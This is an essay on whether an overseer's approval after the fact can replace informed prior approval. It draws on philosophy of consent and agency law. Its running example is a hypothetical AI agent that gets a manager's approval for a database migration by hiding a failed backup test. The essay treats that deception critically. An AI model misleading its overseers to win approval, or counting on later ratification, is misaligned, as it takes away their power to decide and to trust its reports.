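# Disclosure and ratification after the fact as a substitute for fully informed prior approval

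## What the hypothetical test asks and what ratification measures

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, such as moving files, running code or placing orders. The organisation that runs the agent can require it to stop before a risky step and get approval from an overseer, a person with authority to refuse. The overseer often depends on the agent for the facts, which is a problem if the agent gets approval by hiding something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a person consents to an act under a certain description, so an overseer who hears a false description has approved something other than what the agent goes on to do.

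When the deception comes to light, somebody has to decide how much the approval should count. One way, the hypothetical test, is to ask whether the overseer would have approved the action beforehand had they known the concealed facts as well as everything else they knew at the time. The concealed facts are what the agent knew but withheld or misstated.

Nobody ever made that decision, so it cannot be observed. A practical substitute is to disclose the concealed facts afterwards and ask whether the overseer still approves. Approving an act after it is done is called ratification, a term from the law of agency. Doctors who treat unconscious patients and psychologists who deceive experimental subjects faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and much of the careful thinking about it comes from those fields.

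### The test and why it might matter

The closest published idea to the test comes from research ethics. Wilson (2014), in *Counterfactual Consent and the Use of Deception in Research*, says that people give counterfactual consent when they consent and no fact they are unaware of would have made them refuse. In his example, a colleague asks to put his photograph "on the website". He agrees, thinking of the department's site, but the colleague means an unrelated one. He has given counterfactual consent only if he would still have agreed had he known the truth. Wilson calls a deception "counterfactual-defeating" if the truth would have led to a refusal and "counterfactual-compatible" if it would not, and he wants more justification for the first kind.

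The hypothetical test is narrower than Wilson's condition, which covers any unknown fact. If a disk is about to fail and neither the agent nor the overseer knows, the test does not cover the failure, because the agent has concealed nothing. Both standards require less than informed consent. Wilson points out that he was not properly informed about the photograph, whatever he would have said on learning the truth. An approval that passes the hypothetical test is still uninformed, even though better information would not have changed it.

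Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two standard doubts about whether a decision that nobody made should carry any weight. The first is that consent is a power, which has no effect unless someone exercises it. The second is that whatever reasons would have led a person to consent seem to justify the act on their own, so the hypothetical consent adds nothing. Enoch's answer depends on why actual consent matters in a given case. Sometimes the concern is that people will be treated in ways that clash with their deep commitments, which he calls nonalienation, and then the fact that they would have agreed can count. At other times the concern is who has the final say, which he calls sovereignty. If a father asks for the salt and his daughter withholds it for his health, the fact that he would have decided differently under other conditions does not answer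 his complaint. Much of the point of an approval step is that the decision belongs to the overseer, and on Enoch's account, passing the hypothetical test does not answer the complaint that the overseer was denied that decision.

### An invented case: the data migration

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to a new database. The agent asks a manager for permission to start that evening and tells her that it has tested the backup. It has, but it knows that the test failed. Going ahead carries a 10% chance of a $500,000 loss, so the expected loss is 0.10 × $500,000 = $50,000. Postponing costs $30,000. The manager, who cares only about the expected cost, believes that the backup works and says yes. If she had known that the test failed, she would have postponed and been $20,000 better off in expectation, so the answer to the hypothetical test is no.

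In version A the migration succeeds, and the company has saved the $30,000 that a postponement would have cost. In version B the migration causes a $40,000 loss, and undoing it would cost $80,000. (This is a milder fault than the $500,000 disaster. Had the manager allowed for small faults as well, the expected loss would have come out above $50,000 and her reason to refuse would have been stronger.)

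### Why nobody can observe the answer

The invented case stipulates the manager's preferences. With a real overseer, someone has to find them out, and no log or recording can contain the decision the manager would have made if told the truth that evening, because that decision was never made.

Courts routinely handle questions of this form. To award damages, a court compares the claimant's position with what it would have been without the wrong. Teng (2026), in *Loss Counterfactuals*, concedes that the evidence for that hypothetical position is necessarily circumstantial, but denies that this makes it unprovable. Judges also decide, on the balance of probabilities, what was said in unrecorded conversations that the only two participants describe differently. Past habits can serve as evidence. In one case Teng cites, a council had a record of pruning its poplar trees more than it had to, which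 supported the conclusion that it would have done so again. If the manager had postponed three earlier migrations after failed backup tests, that would be the same sort of evidence.

Two of Teng's points also help to define the test. First, imagining that a wrong didn't happen always requires imagining what happened instead. Without its lie, the agent might have kept silent, repaired the backup, or reported the failure, and each of these leads to a different evening. The hypothetical test settles which alternative to imagine by stipulating that the overseer learns the concealed facts. Second, we may not bring present knowledge into the imagined past. The manager in the imagined conversation knows about the 10% risk but doesn't know whether version A or version B will follow.

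Even so, the hypothetical test may not always have a definite answer. Under the substituted judgment standard in medicine, those who decide for an incompetent patient should choose as the patient would have if competent. *What the patient would have decided* (2006) argues that this standard, as commonly stated, is indeterminate in content and so gives little or no guidance. In the migration case, the manager would refuse a 10% risk under almost any way of filling in the details. But at 6% the expected loss is $30,000, the same as the cost of postponing. When the risk is close to 6%, her answer could depend on how the agent phrased the news or how tired she was, and there may be no single fact about what she would have done.

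Asking other people to guess what the overseer would have approved is a poor solution. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) cites a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged patients' end-of-life preferences in a third or more of cases, and another study in which they correctly predicted patients' wishes about joining research only a little more than half the time. If relatives predict this poorly, asking the overseer directly looks attractive.

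### Disclose, ask, record

Someone, preferably not the agent, tells the manager what the agent concealed: the backup test failed, the agent knew it, and the migration had a 10% chance of causing a $500,000 loss. That person then asks whether she approves, and records her answer, the exact wording of the question, and what she already knew about the result. They use her answer to infer what she would have said beforehand, and this inference can go wrong in two ways.

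| | Ratifies afterwards | Rejects afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Would have approved beforehand** | The answers match | False repudiation |
| **Would have refused beforehand** | False ratification | The answers match |

The manager belongs in the bottom row because she would have refused. If she ratifies in version A, pleased with the $30,000 saved, that is a false ratification. Version B can also produce one, despite the loss. Undoing the migration would cost $80,000 and recover at most $40,000, so she may well tell the agent to leave things as they are.

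The example becomes one of false repudiation if the risk is 5%. The expected loss is then $25,000, less than the cost of postponing, and the manager would have approved the migration if she had known the truth. But she later finds out that the agent lied and rejects the migration in anger, even though it may have worked. Her anger may be entirely reasonable, but it is a bad guide to the hypothetical test, in which the agent tells the truth and she has no lie to resent.

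### What changes between the two judgments

The manager who answers afterwards knows how things turned out, whereas beforehand she would have had to weigh a 10% chance. Knowing the result tends to make it seem predictable in retrospect (hindsight bias) and to affect how people judge the decision (outcome bias).

She also has different options. On the evening of the request, she could have postponed for $30,000. By the time anyone asks her in version B, she can no longer postpone and must either accept a $40,000 loss or pay $80,000 to reverse the action. If she says yes then, she is choosing between two options she didn't have beforehand. The harder an action is to reverse, the less her later approval shows about what she would have chosen originally.

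The overseer herself may also have changed, possibly because of the act under review. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later accepted one, and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed her mind. They suggest that being free to refuse may have given her room to reconsider, and that she might have gone on objecting if doctors had operated against her will. They also note that only patients who survive can report afterwards, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Both problems occur in milder forms in offices. After six months on the new database, the manager may prefer it simply because her team has built its work around it, and if the migration had gone badly enough, she might no longer be in the job to answer.

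The disclosure can also be incomplete. Suppose she hears that the backup test failed but never learns that the risk was 10%. If she assumes 1%, she puts the expected loss at $5,000 and ratifies without hesitation. The size of the risk is a material fact, meaning one that could reasonably have affected the decision to approve, so the description she has is still incomplete.

These influences can work in different directions. A good result makes later approval more likely and a bad one makes it less likely, while an expensive reversal makes approval more likely whatever the result. Assuming that every later approval is slightly too generous therefore won't correct for them.

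### Three questions that sound alike

Much confusion about ratification comes from treating the answer to one question as the answer to another. "Would you have approved?" is about the past. It is the hypothetical test put to the person best placed to answer it. "Do you approve now?" is about the present, and can mean either "are you glad it happened?" or "should it stand?" "Do you waive your complaint?" is about what the overseer will still hold against the agent, or against whoever is responsible for the agent.

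Wilkinson and colleagues separate a "Counterfactual question", about what the person would have decided, from a "Future Endorsement question", about whether the person is later glad of a decision or regrets it. They observe that information gathered later in life mostly bears on endorsement. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told his subjects that they were giving electric shocks in a study of learning, but the shocks were fake and he was studying obedience. He later reported that 83.7% said they were glad to have taken part. Wilson mentions the figure while discussing whether researchers could ask subjects at debriefing if they would have agreed had they known the facts. The figure doesn't measure how many would have agreed, because a subject could value what the experiment taught him and still be certain that he would have turned it down.

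Being glad of an act's outcome and waiving a complaint about the act can also occur separately. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) imagines that a prankster throws his bag into a river when neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. Chwang could be glad of how things turned out and still demand payment for his soaked belongings. He also gives a real example of waiver without gladness, in which a graduate student cited a draft of his paper and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish to see the draft cited, but he did not mind and said so.

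The manager in version A can therefore say, without contradicting herself, that she would have refused, that she is glad the migration went ahead, and that she still intends to hold the lie against the agent. A form with only an "approve" box would leave out most of that answer.

### Two uses of a later yes

An overseer's ratification is evidence that she would have approved beforehand, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often people who would have refused ratify anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all overseers would have approved, and that 95% of those ratify afterwards. If 80% of those who would have refused also ratify, a ratification raises the probability of prior approval only from 50% to about 54%, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54. If only 20% of them ratify, it raises the probability to about 83%. Wilson is cautious about such evidence, partly because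 people who have recently been deceived may not be reliable or candid judges, and he suggests also polling others who have read a full description of the study.

Ratification can also be a new act. Chwang distinguishes subsequent consent from counterfactual consent, which nobody actually gives. He argues that subsequent consent matters because it expresses an attitude of not minding, in which the person gives up the right to demand compensation. This changes what the agent may be held to from then on, and it need not match any earlier preference. In version B, the manager can say that she would have refused but is letting the matter drop. Her ratification is then a valid waiver, though it would be misleading as evidence that she would have approved beforehand.

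Knowing the outcome makes a manager's later approval less reliable as evidence of what she would have approved beforehand, but it makes her waiver better informed, since she knows exactly what she is forgiving. A fault in how the waiver came about would undermine it. Chwang discounts consent, given before or after the act, that someone produces by bypassing the person's reasoning, as brainwashing does.

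Chwang and other defenders of subsequent consent hold that approval given afterward can make up for the approval the agent never properly obtained, because it has the same moral force as consent given in advance. A more cautious view is that later approval is only evidence of what the overseer would have decided, and that the strength of this evidence depends on the conditions under which the overseer was asked. Sceptics reply that later approval can neither repair the missing approval nor serve as evidence, because the time for deciding has passed and the overseer now knows too much about what followed.

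## Whether a later yes can count as consent

Philosophers took up later consent while trying to justify paternalism, which is interfering with people for their own good. Liberals distrust paternalism because it overrides a person's choices, but if that person later agrees to the interference, it might rest on consent after all. An agent that hides a failed backup test need not be acting for the overseer's good, but her later approval raises the same question of whether a yes given after an act can substitute for one given before it.

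### The parent's wager and Carter's conditions

In a brief passage of *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will one day see their wisdom. He called this "future-oriented consent" because it depends on what the child will come to welcome, whatever the child thinks now. He offered the idea as a moral limit on parental power. For adults, he instead asked which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance as insurance against their own weakness and ignorance. He warned that disputes about what rational people would accept can be disguised disputes about values. The hypothetical test has the same problem if whoever applies it replaces the actual manager with a more sensible one.

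Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, noted that Dworkin had not followed up his own lead, and built a theory on actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, lists her conditions before attacking them. Interference is justified if the person explicitly consents before or after it, or is disposed afterwards to consent when asked or on receiving a relevant piece of information. Carter's master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), had already set out the exceptions. Consent does not justify the interference if someone obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it rests on missing information or a logical error. A manager who ratifies the migration after hearing about the failed test, but not about the 10% risk, would fall under the exception for missing information.

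Carter's clause about being disposed to consent on receiving information looks much like the hypothetical test but differs in timing. It concerns what the person would say after the interference, on learning the missing fact, and someone can find that out by disclosing the fact and asking. In a note, Van De Veer draws a related distinction between later consent and what he calls "Hypothetical Atemporal Consent", which requires only that a person would consent under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever hold.

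### Both or neither

By the time Chwang wrote, most philosophers had dismissed later consent and mentioned it only in passing. He defends it by arguing that each objection to it applies equally to prior consent. Everyone agrees that prior consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, so an objection that would also defeat prior consent must be flawed.

Chwang first considers a point made by Peter Gardner, a philosopher of education. Gardner had pointed out that adults remember their childhoods too fondly and make light of what they suffered at school, so they will approve of their upbringing too readily. Chwang replies that people can be too optimistic about the future as well. Someone can agree to a future procedure without thinking about its drawbacks, and he argues that this discredits badly informed consent whenever it is given. He allows that these distortions might turn out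 to be more common in later consent, but says they would at most be a reason to restrict consent, whether prior or later, to cases where they do not operate.

This is a good method against the claim that later consent can never count, but it cannot show that later consent is as trustworthy as prior consent, because both can fail and one may still fail far more often. An organisation deciding whether to rely on a later yes needs to know how often it will go wrong, and Chwang, who is arguing about principle, does not try to say. Answering objections also doesn't give a positive reason to accept later consent, and for that he relies on an account of what consent is.

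### Being glad and not minding

Critics often assume that later consent means gratitude, which makes the idea easy to reject. Van De Veer imagines a gang that knocks a traveller unconscious, so that he misses a plane that later explodes. The traveller may well be grateful, but he did not consent to the assault. Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, imagines that his wife leaves him for another man and that he then marries someone he loves more. He comes to believe that his first wife did him a favour. If the division of their property depended on whether he had consented to the separation, she could hardly argue that he had now consented to it.

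Chwang agrees with the critics about such cases but denies that they concern consent. Being grateful for something, or welcoming it, involves wanting it, whereas people consent to things they do not want. A man may agree to eat at his friend's favourite restaurant although he would prefer his own, because he would rather concede than risk losing the argument and eating alone. Consent does require not minding, an attitude in which the person gives up any claim over the act. Having no opinion is not enough. Chwang is tempted to call this attitude forgiveness when it comes after the act, but he hesitates because some people think a person can forgive a brother's betrayal and still sue him.

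The distinction deals with the cases of the hoodlums and the departed wife, but it also rules out many of the cases that made later consent attractive. In Chwang's sense, Dworkin's grown-up child does not consent to the old restrictions by welcoming them, and a manager does not consent by calling the new database a great improvement.

It is harder to explain how not minding amounts to permission. Telling someone before an act that you do not mind leaves them free to go ahead, but giving up a claim to compensation afterwards looks more like forgiving a debt. Forgiveness ends the debt, but the borrower still owed the money until then. Chwang holds that not minding has the same moral force before and after the act, and Van De Veer's main objection is to this claim.

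### Reaching into the past

A person who can give up a right keeps it until she gives it up. If the manager gives hers up on Friday, she still had it on Monday, when the agent started the migration without valid approval. Van De Veer found it "surpassingly mysterious" that later consent could remove an earlier right, and he wondered whether defenders of this view had to assume that causes can work backwards in time.

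Chwang answers that not minding something that has already happened is not mysterious. He adds that later events can settle what someone had the power to do earlier. For example, a borrower can get a loan today because of the repayments he will make in the future. John Stuart Mill thought that an official could seize a man stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. Chwang traces the official's power to the consent that the man will give once he understands the danger.

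The first of these answers is right, and it defeats the objection that later consent is incoherent. The examples are less convincing. A bank lends because it expects repayment, and a borrower who defaults has still had a loan. In the bridge example, suppose the man condemns the official who rescued him. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that his complaint would make any further interference wrong but would leave the original rescue justified, so long as nobody knew at the time that he would object. If so, the official never needed the man's later consent.

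*It's Good to be Autonomous* (Witmer-Rich, 2011) attributes much of this disagreement to different ideas of what consent is for. If its purpose is to give people control over what happens to them, later consent cannot serve that purpose, because the act is over. But if consent matters because people are the best judges of their own interests, a view Witmer-Rich finds in Mill, later consent makes sense. It may deserve more weight than prior consent, since people know more about an experience once they have had it, just as their opinion of a film is worth more after they have seen it. On this view, a later yes can change whether the act counts as a wrong against the person.

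Approval steps usually serve both purposes. The manager's later yes can help establish whether the migration was good for the company, but it cannot let her make the decision that the agent had already made without her. Van De Veer's objection therefore succeeds for an approval step whose main purpose is control, even though later consent is coherent.

### Dying before the answer

Van De Veer raised another difficulty in a later book. The person might die in an accident before consenting, so the morality of the original act would depend on luck. Husak makes a similar point about a father who withholds his four-year-old's ice cream until the boy has eaten his vegetables. If a bus kills the boy before he is old enough to appreciate the rule, the father was no less justified in imposing it.

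Chwang replies that these critics switch between two standards. By a factual standard, whether an act was right depends on the actual facts, and by an evidential standard it depends on what the person acting could reasonably expect. On the factual standard, death can defeat later consent, but bad luck can also defeat prior consent, as when a malicious colleague convinces a surgeon that a patient has agreed to an operation she has in fact refused. On the evidential standard, the surgeon has done nothing wrong, and neither has someone who reasonably expected a later yes that death prevented. Chwang concedes that later consent may in practice be much riskier to rely on than prior consent.

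Chwang is right that critics have to choose one standard and stick to it. But the evidential standard makes the later yes nearly irrelevant. He says that, strictly speaking, consent then conveys no power, because the moral authority comes from the justified expectation of it. In the migration case, whether the agent acted rightly would depend on how confidently it could predict the manager's answer, not on what she actually answered.

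Treating expected ratification as permission would be a dangerous rule for agents. If the manager ratifies anything that works, the agent can expect about a 90% chance of ratification, even though going ahead is worse in expectation than postponing. An agent that followed this rule would keep taking gambles that usually save a little money and occasionally lose a great deal.

The obvious fix is to let expected consent excuse only those who had no chance to ask. Mill's official qualifies because he has no time to give a warning. The agent did have a chance to ask, since it was already talking to the manager and could have told her about the failed test in the same message.

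### Changing one's mind

People who consent later have usually changed their minds, and they may change them again. Tziporah Kasachkoff made this point in a 1994 article on whether gratitude can justify paternalism. She asked what to make of a person who becomes grateful for an interference but then comes to regret it, and whether there is a limit to how many such reversals should count.

Chwang points out that people also vacillate before an act. Counting only the last opinion before the act does not solve this problem, because a patient may say no while sober and then yes while drunk just before it. Even if it did, a defender of later consent could propose a matching rule that counts only the first opinion after the act. Chwang also considers two proposals. Joel Feinberg would follow the most voluntary decision, perhaps favoring the earlier one when two are equally voluntary, while Dworkin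 would let earlier consent stand if it explicitly ruled out a later change of mind.

Neither proposal fully satisfies Chwang. He imagines a creature that is confused for all but five minutes of its life and usually likes wearing its red hat. In those five lucid minutes, it decides that the hat is demeaning and orders that nobody ever let it wear the hat again. Chwang says he does not know whether to obey the order.

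In a 2004 article that Chwang singles out as an exception to the general neglect of later consent, John Davis denies that respecting people's autonomy always means following their current preferences. When two of a person's preferences conflict, the person may have a third preference about which one to follow, and Davis holds that this third preference should govern. People who are losing their competence may have formed it earlier, as in a living will, while children and others whose competence is growing may form it later.

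Overseers such as the manager could therefore say, before any particular request, whether their later approval should count if an agent ever misleads them. Without such a statement, Davis's approach is harder to apply. The manager is as competent on Friday as she was on Monday, and the main difference is in what she knows, so her competence gives no indication of which judgment she would want others to follow.

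Dougherty, in *Fickle Consent*, gives priority to a refusal in force at the time of the act. In his example, Alfred has long wanted an earring and has arranged for a friend to pierce his ear. On the day, he loses his nerve and calls it off. The friend knows that Alfred always regains his courage afterwards and will say that the piercing would have been fine, but it would still be wrong to go ahead. Dougherty thinks this is because a general rule giving priority to present refusals serves people's interests best. He doubts that any feature of the single act explains it.

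Chwang shows that changes of mind cause trouble for prior consent too, but there it is easier to contain. Changes of mind before an act have to stop when the act begins, and Dougherty's rule then gives a definite answer, whereas changes afterwards can go on for years. A company can impose an end by treating the manager's recorded waiver as final, as it would a signed settlement. This works for waivers, but it doesn't make her first or last opinion a reliable guide to what she would have said on the evening of the request.

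### When the act produces the consent

A mad scientist could operate on people and then brainwash them into consenting to it. Religious cults may do something similar over many years by restricting their children while teaching them values that make the restrictions seem right. Ordinary parents do this too, which makes it hard to say exactly what is objectionable about it.

Chwang first treats brainwashing as a forced change of mind, in which the victim's earlier opinion should count for more. This does not cover children raised in a cult, who never had an earlier opinion, so for them he looks at how the consent was caused. Brainwashing produces consent by bypassing the person's reasoning, whereas the man pulled back from the bridge still uses his own judgment to decide whether he minds. Brainwashing someone into prior consent would invalidate that consent for the same reason. Chwang admits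 that his boundary between acceptable and unacceptable causes of consent is vague.

He has a good answer to anyone who thinks every later yes is tainted, but testing whether someone's reasoning was bypassed is too narrow for an agent that lies. Deceived people can reason well from false premises, as the manager did when she approved the migration. She would do so again if the agent wrote the disclosure and left out the 10% risk. Carter's exception for missing information covers this case better.

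Other influences are harder to classify, such as the manager's growing attachment to the migration's results, or an AI system's influence on the people who evaluate it. Neither looks much like brainwashing, and both can affect someone who has all the relevant facts. We can't tell how strong they are from philosophical argument alone.

### Acts that a later yes does not excuse

The most serious objection concerns rape. Chwang considers a Don Juan who has sex with women who refuse him and is justifiably confident that they will all change their attitude afterwards. He commits rape, whatever the women say later.

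Chwang first suggests that readers are imagining women who are later glad of the encounter. If the women did not welcome it even in retrospect but still did not mind it, he says, then arguably Don Juan was permitted to do what he did. Few people will accept this, and Chwang does not rest his case on it. His second reply is that sex requires special rules, under which a refusal typically outweighs consent given at another time. It is also rape if a woman agrees in advance and refuses at the time, yet nobody infers that prior consent is worthless. A man who agrees to sell his Beatles albums for $50 and wants to back out the next day deserves less protection for his change of mind than she does.

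The second reply works only for sex, and the problem also arises in surgery. *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) describes a patient with a broken nose who clearly tells his surgeon that he does not want any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does it anyway. The patient loves his new nose and says that he would have consented if he had known how it would look. Sun holds that the surgeon has still seriously wronged him.

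Chwang could answer that this patient is merely glad, so Sun varies the case. Now the patient wakes up upset, but not enough to press charges, and after a few years he no longer minds. By Chwang's account, he has now consented. Sun takes this to imply that the surgeon did not act wrongly, which she finds implausible. She explains that people can decide not to press charges even when they were wronged.

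This is the best argument against Chwang's view. He could extend the special rules from sex to surgery, but they would then cover many of the acts for which consent matters most. Dougherty also gives a property example, in which Bethany withdraws her permission for someone to cross her lawn because she wrongly suspects him of taking her garden gnome. He can prove his innocence and knows she will later say that crossing would have been fine, but he still may not cross today. Later consent is more plausible for acts that nobody had refused, such as the student's citation of Chwang's draft.

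The migration does not fit neatly on either side. The manager never refused it, because she thought she was agreeing to something safer. Sun limits her paper to serious intrusions on the body and sets property aside, noting that a gift can be irrevocable consent to someone else's taking one's property. So her main argument, which is about bodily integrity, does not carry over to customer records. But the point about declining to press charges applies just as well in an office. And it would be perverse to let the agent benefit from the lack of a refusal when its own lie is why the manager did not refuse.

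### The manager's yes in version A

In version A the migration succeeds and saves the company $30,000. Someone then tells the manager everything the agent concealed, and she replies, "If I had known it would work, I would have said yes." Sun's first patient says much the same about his nose. The manager's reply is sincere and probably true, but it doesn't satisfy the hypothetical test, because the agent could not have told her that evening that the migration would work. If it had told her about the failed test and the risk, as it could have, she would have postponed.

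Suppose she says instead that she does not mind and will not pursue the matter. If she is calm, fully informed and in no hurry, she has given later consent in Chwang's sense. But Sun's reasoning suggests that the agent wronged her and she has chosen to let it go.

The company can close the complaint without deciding whether Chwang or Sun is right, but it cannot ignore their disagreement if it later uses the record to decide what the agent may do unsupervised. If Chwang is right, the record would show a migration with consent, but if Sun is right, it would show one without consent that happened to turn out well, which is a poor reason to give the agent more freedom.

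Neither view supports treating the manager's yes as evidence of what she would have said beforehand. Chwang offers later consent as an alternative to counterfactual consent, which he thinks may be a less reputable justification. Anyone who cites him to defend ratification as such evidence is using his conclusion for a purpose he did not intend.

Chwang's concession about bias causes a further difficulty in version A. He is willing to restrict later consent to cases where distortions such as nostalgia do not operate. A manager who is pleased with a $30,000 saving may well make light of the risk she ran, much as Gardner's adults make light of their schooldays. Anyone applying Chwang's restriction would have to find out whether she is doing this, and could not learn it from her yes alone.

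The manager can surrender her own claim, but not any claims held by the customers whose records the agent put at risk. Whether she can surrender the company's claim depends on how much authority the company has given her.

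## What the law requires of ratification, and when it refuses to guess about consent

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, determines whether the manager can give up a claim on her company's behalf. The person who acts is called the agent, and the person represented is called the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from the standard American summary of this law, an agent has actual authority if, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act done.

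If a human employee had run the migration, he would have trouble meeting that definition. He heard the manager say yes, but he knew she thought the backup worked. He could hardly have believed she wanted him to start the migration with a backup that had failed its test.

In *Ratification*, DeMott describes ratification as a one-sided act in which the principal agrees to be bound by something the agent did without authority. If the ratification is effective, the legal consequences are the same as if the agent had had actual authority. DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, compares its rules with those of several other countries.

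### What makes a ratification effective

Sections 4.01 to 4.07 of the Restatement set the conditions for ratification. The principal must show assent, in words or by conduct that justifies the assumption that she consents, and someone must have done the act, or claimed to be doing it, on her behalf. She must also know the material facts. Under section 4.06, a ratification does not bind a principal who lacked that knowledge and was unaware of the gap. If the manager hears about the failed test but not about the 10% risk, and thinks she has heard everything, she can withdraw her approval.

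A principal who knows that she lacks some of the facts can choose to ratify anyway. The Restatement treats advance consent to an agent's disloyalty similarly. The agent must act in good faith and disclose every fact that it knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, except facts that the principal has said she does not want to know. A manager who says "spare me the details, it's fine" may therefore give a valid waiver, but her answer does not show what she would have said if she had heard the details.

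Her assent must also be to something specific. DeMott describes *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled his client's car-accident claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered the same amount from the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer then argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking the money, though people often accept compensation for a wrong without approving of it. The court refused to decide the question without further investigation of the facts, because nothing in the papers he had signed indicated that accepting the payment would ratify anything.

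Courts are similarly cautious about silence. They may infer consent when a principal knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act, but DeMott notes that the principal may not have known the details, or may have had an independent right to the benefit. South African courts infer ratification from conduct only if it has no other reasonable interpretation. By that standard, a manager who keeps using the new database has not ratified the migration, since she may just need a database.

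Under section 4.02, a ratification has no effect in favour of a person who brought it about by misrepresentation, or by other conduct that would make a contract voidable. An agent that wrote a misleading disclosure therefore could not rely on the resulting approval.

Timing matters mainly because of third parties, the outsiders the agent dealt with. Under section 4.05, a principal cannot ratify once circumstances have changed so that binding the third party would be unfair, or once the third party has withdrawn. Other countries force the principal to decide. In Germany, the third party can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence counts as a refusal. A set of European contract principles once treated silence as ratification, but a later version reversed this. Anyone who asks overseers to review an agent's conduct must also decide whether silence counts as approval. If it does, overseers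 who never read the disclosure will be counted as having approved.

Finally, section 4.07 prevents a principal from ratifying only the parts of a transaction she likes. A principal who ratifies a contract must also accept responsibility for any misrepresentations the agent used to get it. This protects the third party from being held to a bargain it never made. But someone trying to learn what an overseer would have approved needs a separate answer about each part, because she might have accepted the migration and refused the timing.

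American courts also let a principal who lacked legal capacity when the agent acted, for instance because she was a child, ratify the act once she has capacity. This suggests that the courts are not trying to reconstruct an earlier decision, since she could not have given binding consent at the time. English and Scottish courts require capacity at both times, as the previous American Restatement did, but DeMott reports that the drafters of the third Restatement found little support for that requirement in recent cases.

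### A yes that waits for the market

DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, which its holder can use or ignore after seeing how prices have moved. A principal who learns of an unauthorised contract can check the current market, and even shop around for a better deal, before deciding whether to adopt it. This choice is therefore worth something to her even if she never ratifies. Meanwhile, the third party, who thinks the contract already binds both sides, may pass up other offers.

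Suppose an agent without authority contracts to buy 1,000 tonnes of grain at $100 a tonne, plus $2 a tonne for storage. The market price is equally likely to rise to $120 or fall to $80. If the agent had asked first, the principal would have refused, because she would have faced an expected loss of $2,000, the cost of storage. If she can decide after the price moves, she ratifies the contract when the price has risen, gaining $18,000, and rejects it when the price has fallen, avoiding a loss of $22,000. The option to decide later is worth 0.5 × $18,000 = $9,000 to her, although the contract was a bad one when the agent made it.

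She ratifies half the time, and each time it is a false ratification. If a discount of $2 a tonne replaces the storage charge, the contract has an expected gain of $2,000. The principal would have approved it beforehand, but she will still reject it whenever the price falls, so half the cases are now false repudiations. In both versions she makes the best decision she can with the information she now has, without a biased memory or a lapse of reasoning, so her decision is much better evidence of the price of grain than of what she would have said beforehand.

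Legal systems differ in how far they limit this advantage. In the United States, the third party may withdraw at any time before ratification, which gives them an option too. In England, ratification takes effect from the time of the agent's act and overrides an attempted withdrawal. DeMott calls the doctrine a trade-off between respect for the principal's consent and fairness to those who dealt with the agent. Unlike the hypothetical test, that trade-off does not require the principal to ignore what she has learned since the agent acted.

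### Ratifying to avoid a loss

Unlike the grain buyer, a principal often cannot walk away from a bad contract without loss, and the Restatement has a special rule for this situation. Its illustration, based on the California case *Pacific Vinegar & Pickle Works v. Smith* (1907), concerns an agent who lends the principal's money without authority to a borrower who then becomes insolvent. To recover the money, the principal files a claim in the bankruptcy, and so treats the loan as hers. The agent is still liable to her for having made it.

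Without such a rule, the agent would benefit more from causing a larger problem, because the principal would have to choose between recovering what she could from the bankrupt borrower and keeping her claim against the agent. DeMott explains that a principal may ratify to avoid a greater loss, without wishing to approve everything the agent did.

In version B of the migration, the manager keeps the new database because undoing the migration would cost more than it could recover. By analogy with the illustration, keeping it should not count as forgiving the lie.

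The manager in Version A is less protected, because the American exception covers a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss, and she is ratifying to keep a saving. Ratification ordinarily waives the principal's claims against the agent and revives the agent's claim to commission, so by writing only "approved" she could give up more than she meant to. French and Belgian law allow her to ratify while expressly reserving her rights against the agent, and English law allows ratification for one purpose and not another. A review form can do the same by asking separately whether she accepts the result and whether she has a complaint against the agent.

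### "They would have agreed if asked"

An agent who has neither prior approval nor ratification may argue that the principal would have consented if asked. English judges have mostly rejected this argument when the agent is a fiduciary, meaning someone who has undertaken to act for another with undivided loyalty, such as a trustee, a solicitor or a company director.

*Brickenden v London Loan & Savings Co* (1934) is a famous statement of this refusal to guess about consent. A solicitor acting for a mortgage lender did not tell it that part of the loan would pay off earlier mortgages in which he had an interest. The security turned out to be inadequate. The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Canada, held that once a court finds the undisclosed facts material, it should not speculate about what the client would have done had it known them. Materiality is easier to establish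 than what the client would have done, because a fact can be capable of affecting a decision without changing it.

In *Gray v New Augarita Porcupine Mines* (1952), Gray, a director of a mining company, had issued himself large blocks of its shares at an 80% discount and sold them at much higher prices. New directors later agreed to waive all claims against him in return for certain assets. The Privy Council held that this release did not protect his profits, because the company had given it without knowing the full facts. Gray argued that the facts would have made no difference because the directors were desperate for cash and would have settled anyway. Lord Radcliffe accepted that there might be some truth in this, but called it "an irrelevant speculation".

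In *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005), two sisters bought a hotel with a man who claimed to be putting in £500,000 in cash. His contribution was largely illusory and included a secret commission of £369,000 from the seller. The trial judge found that, if he had told the truth, the sisters would still have gone ahead but would have given him a smaller share of the profits. The Court of Appeal nevertheless made him surrender his entire profit on the resale, with one judge dissenting.

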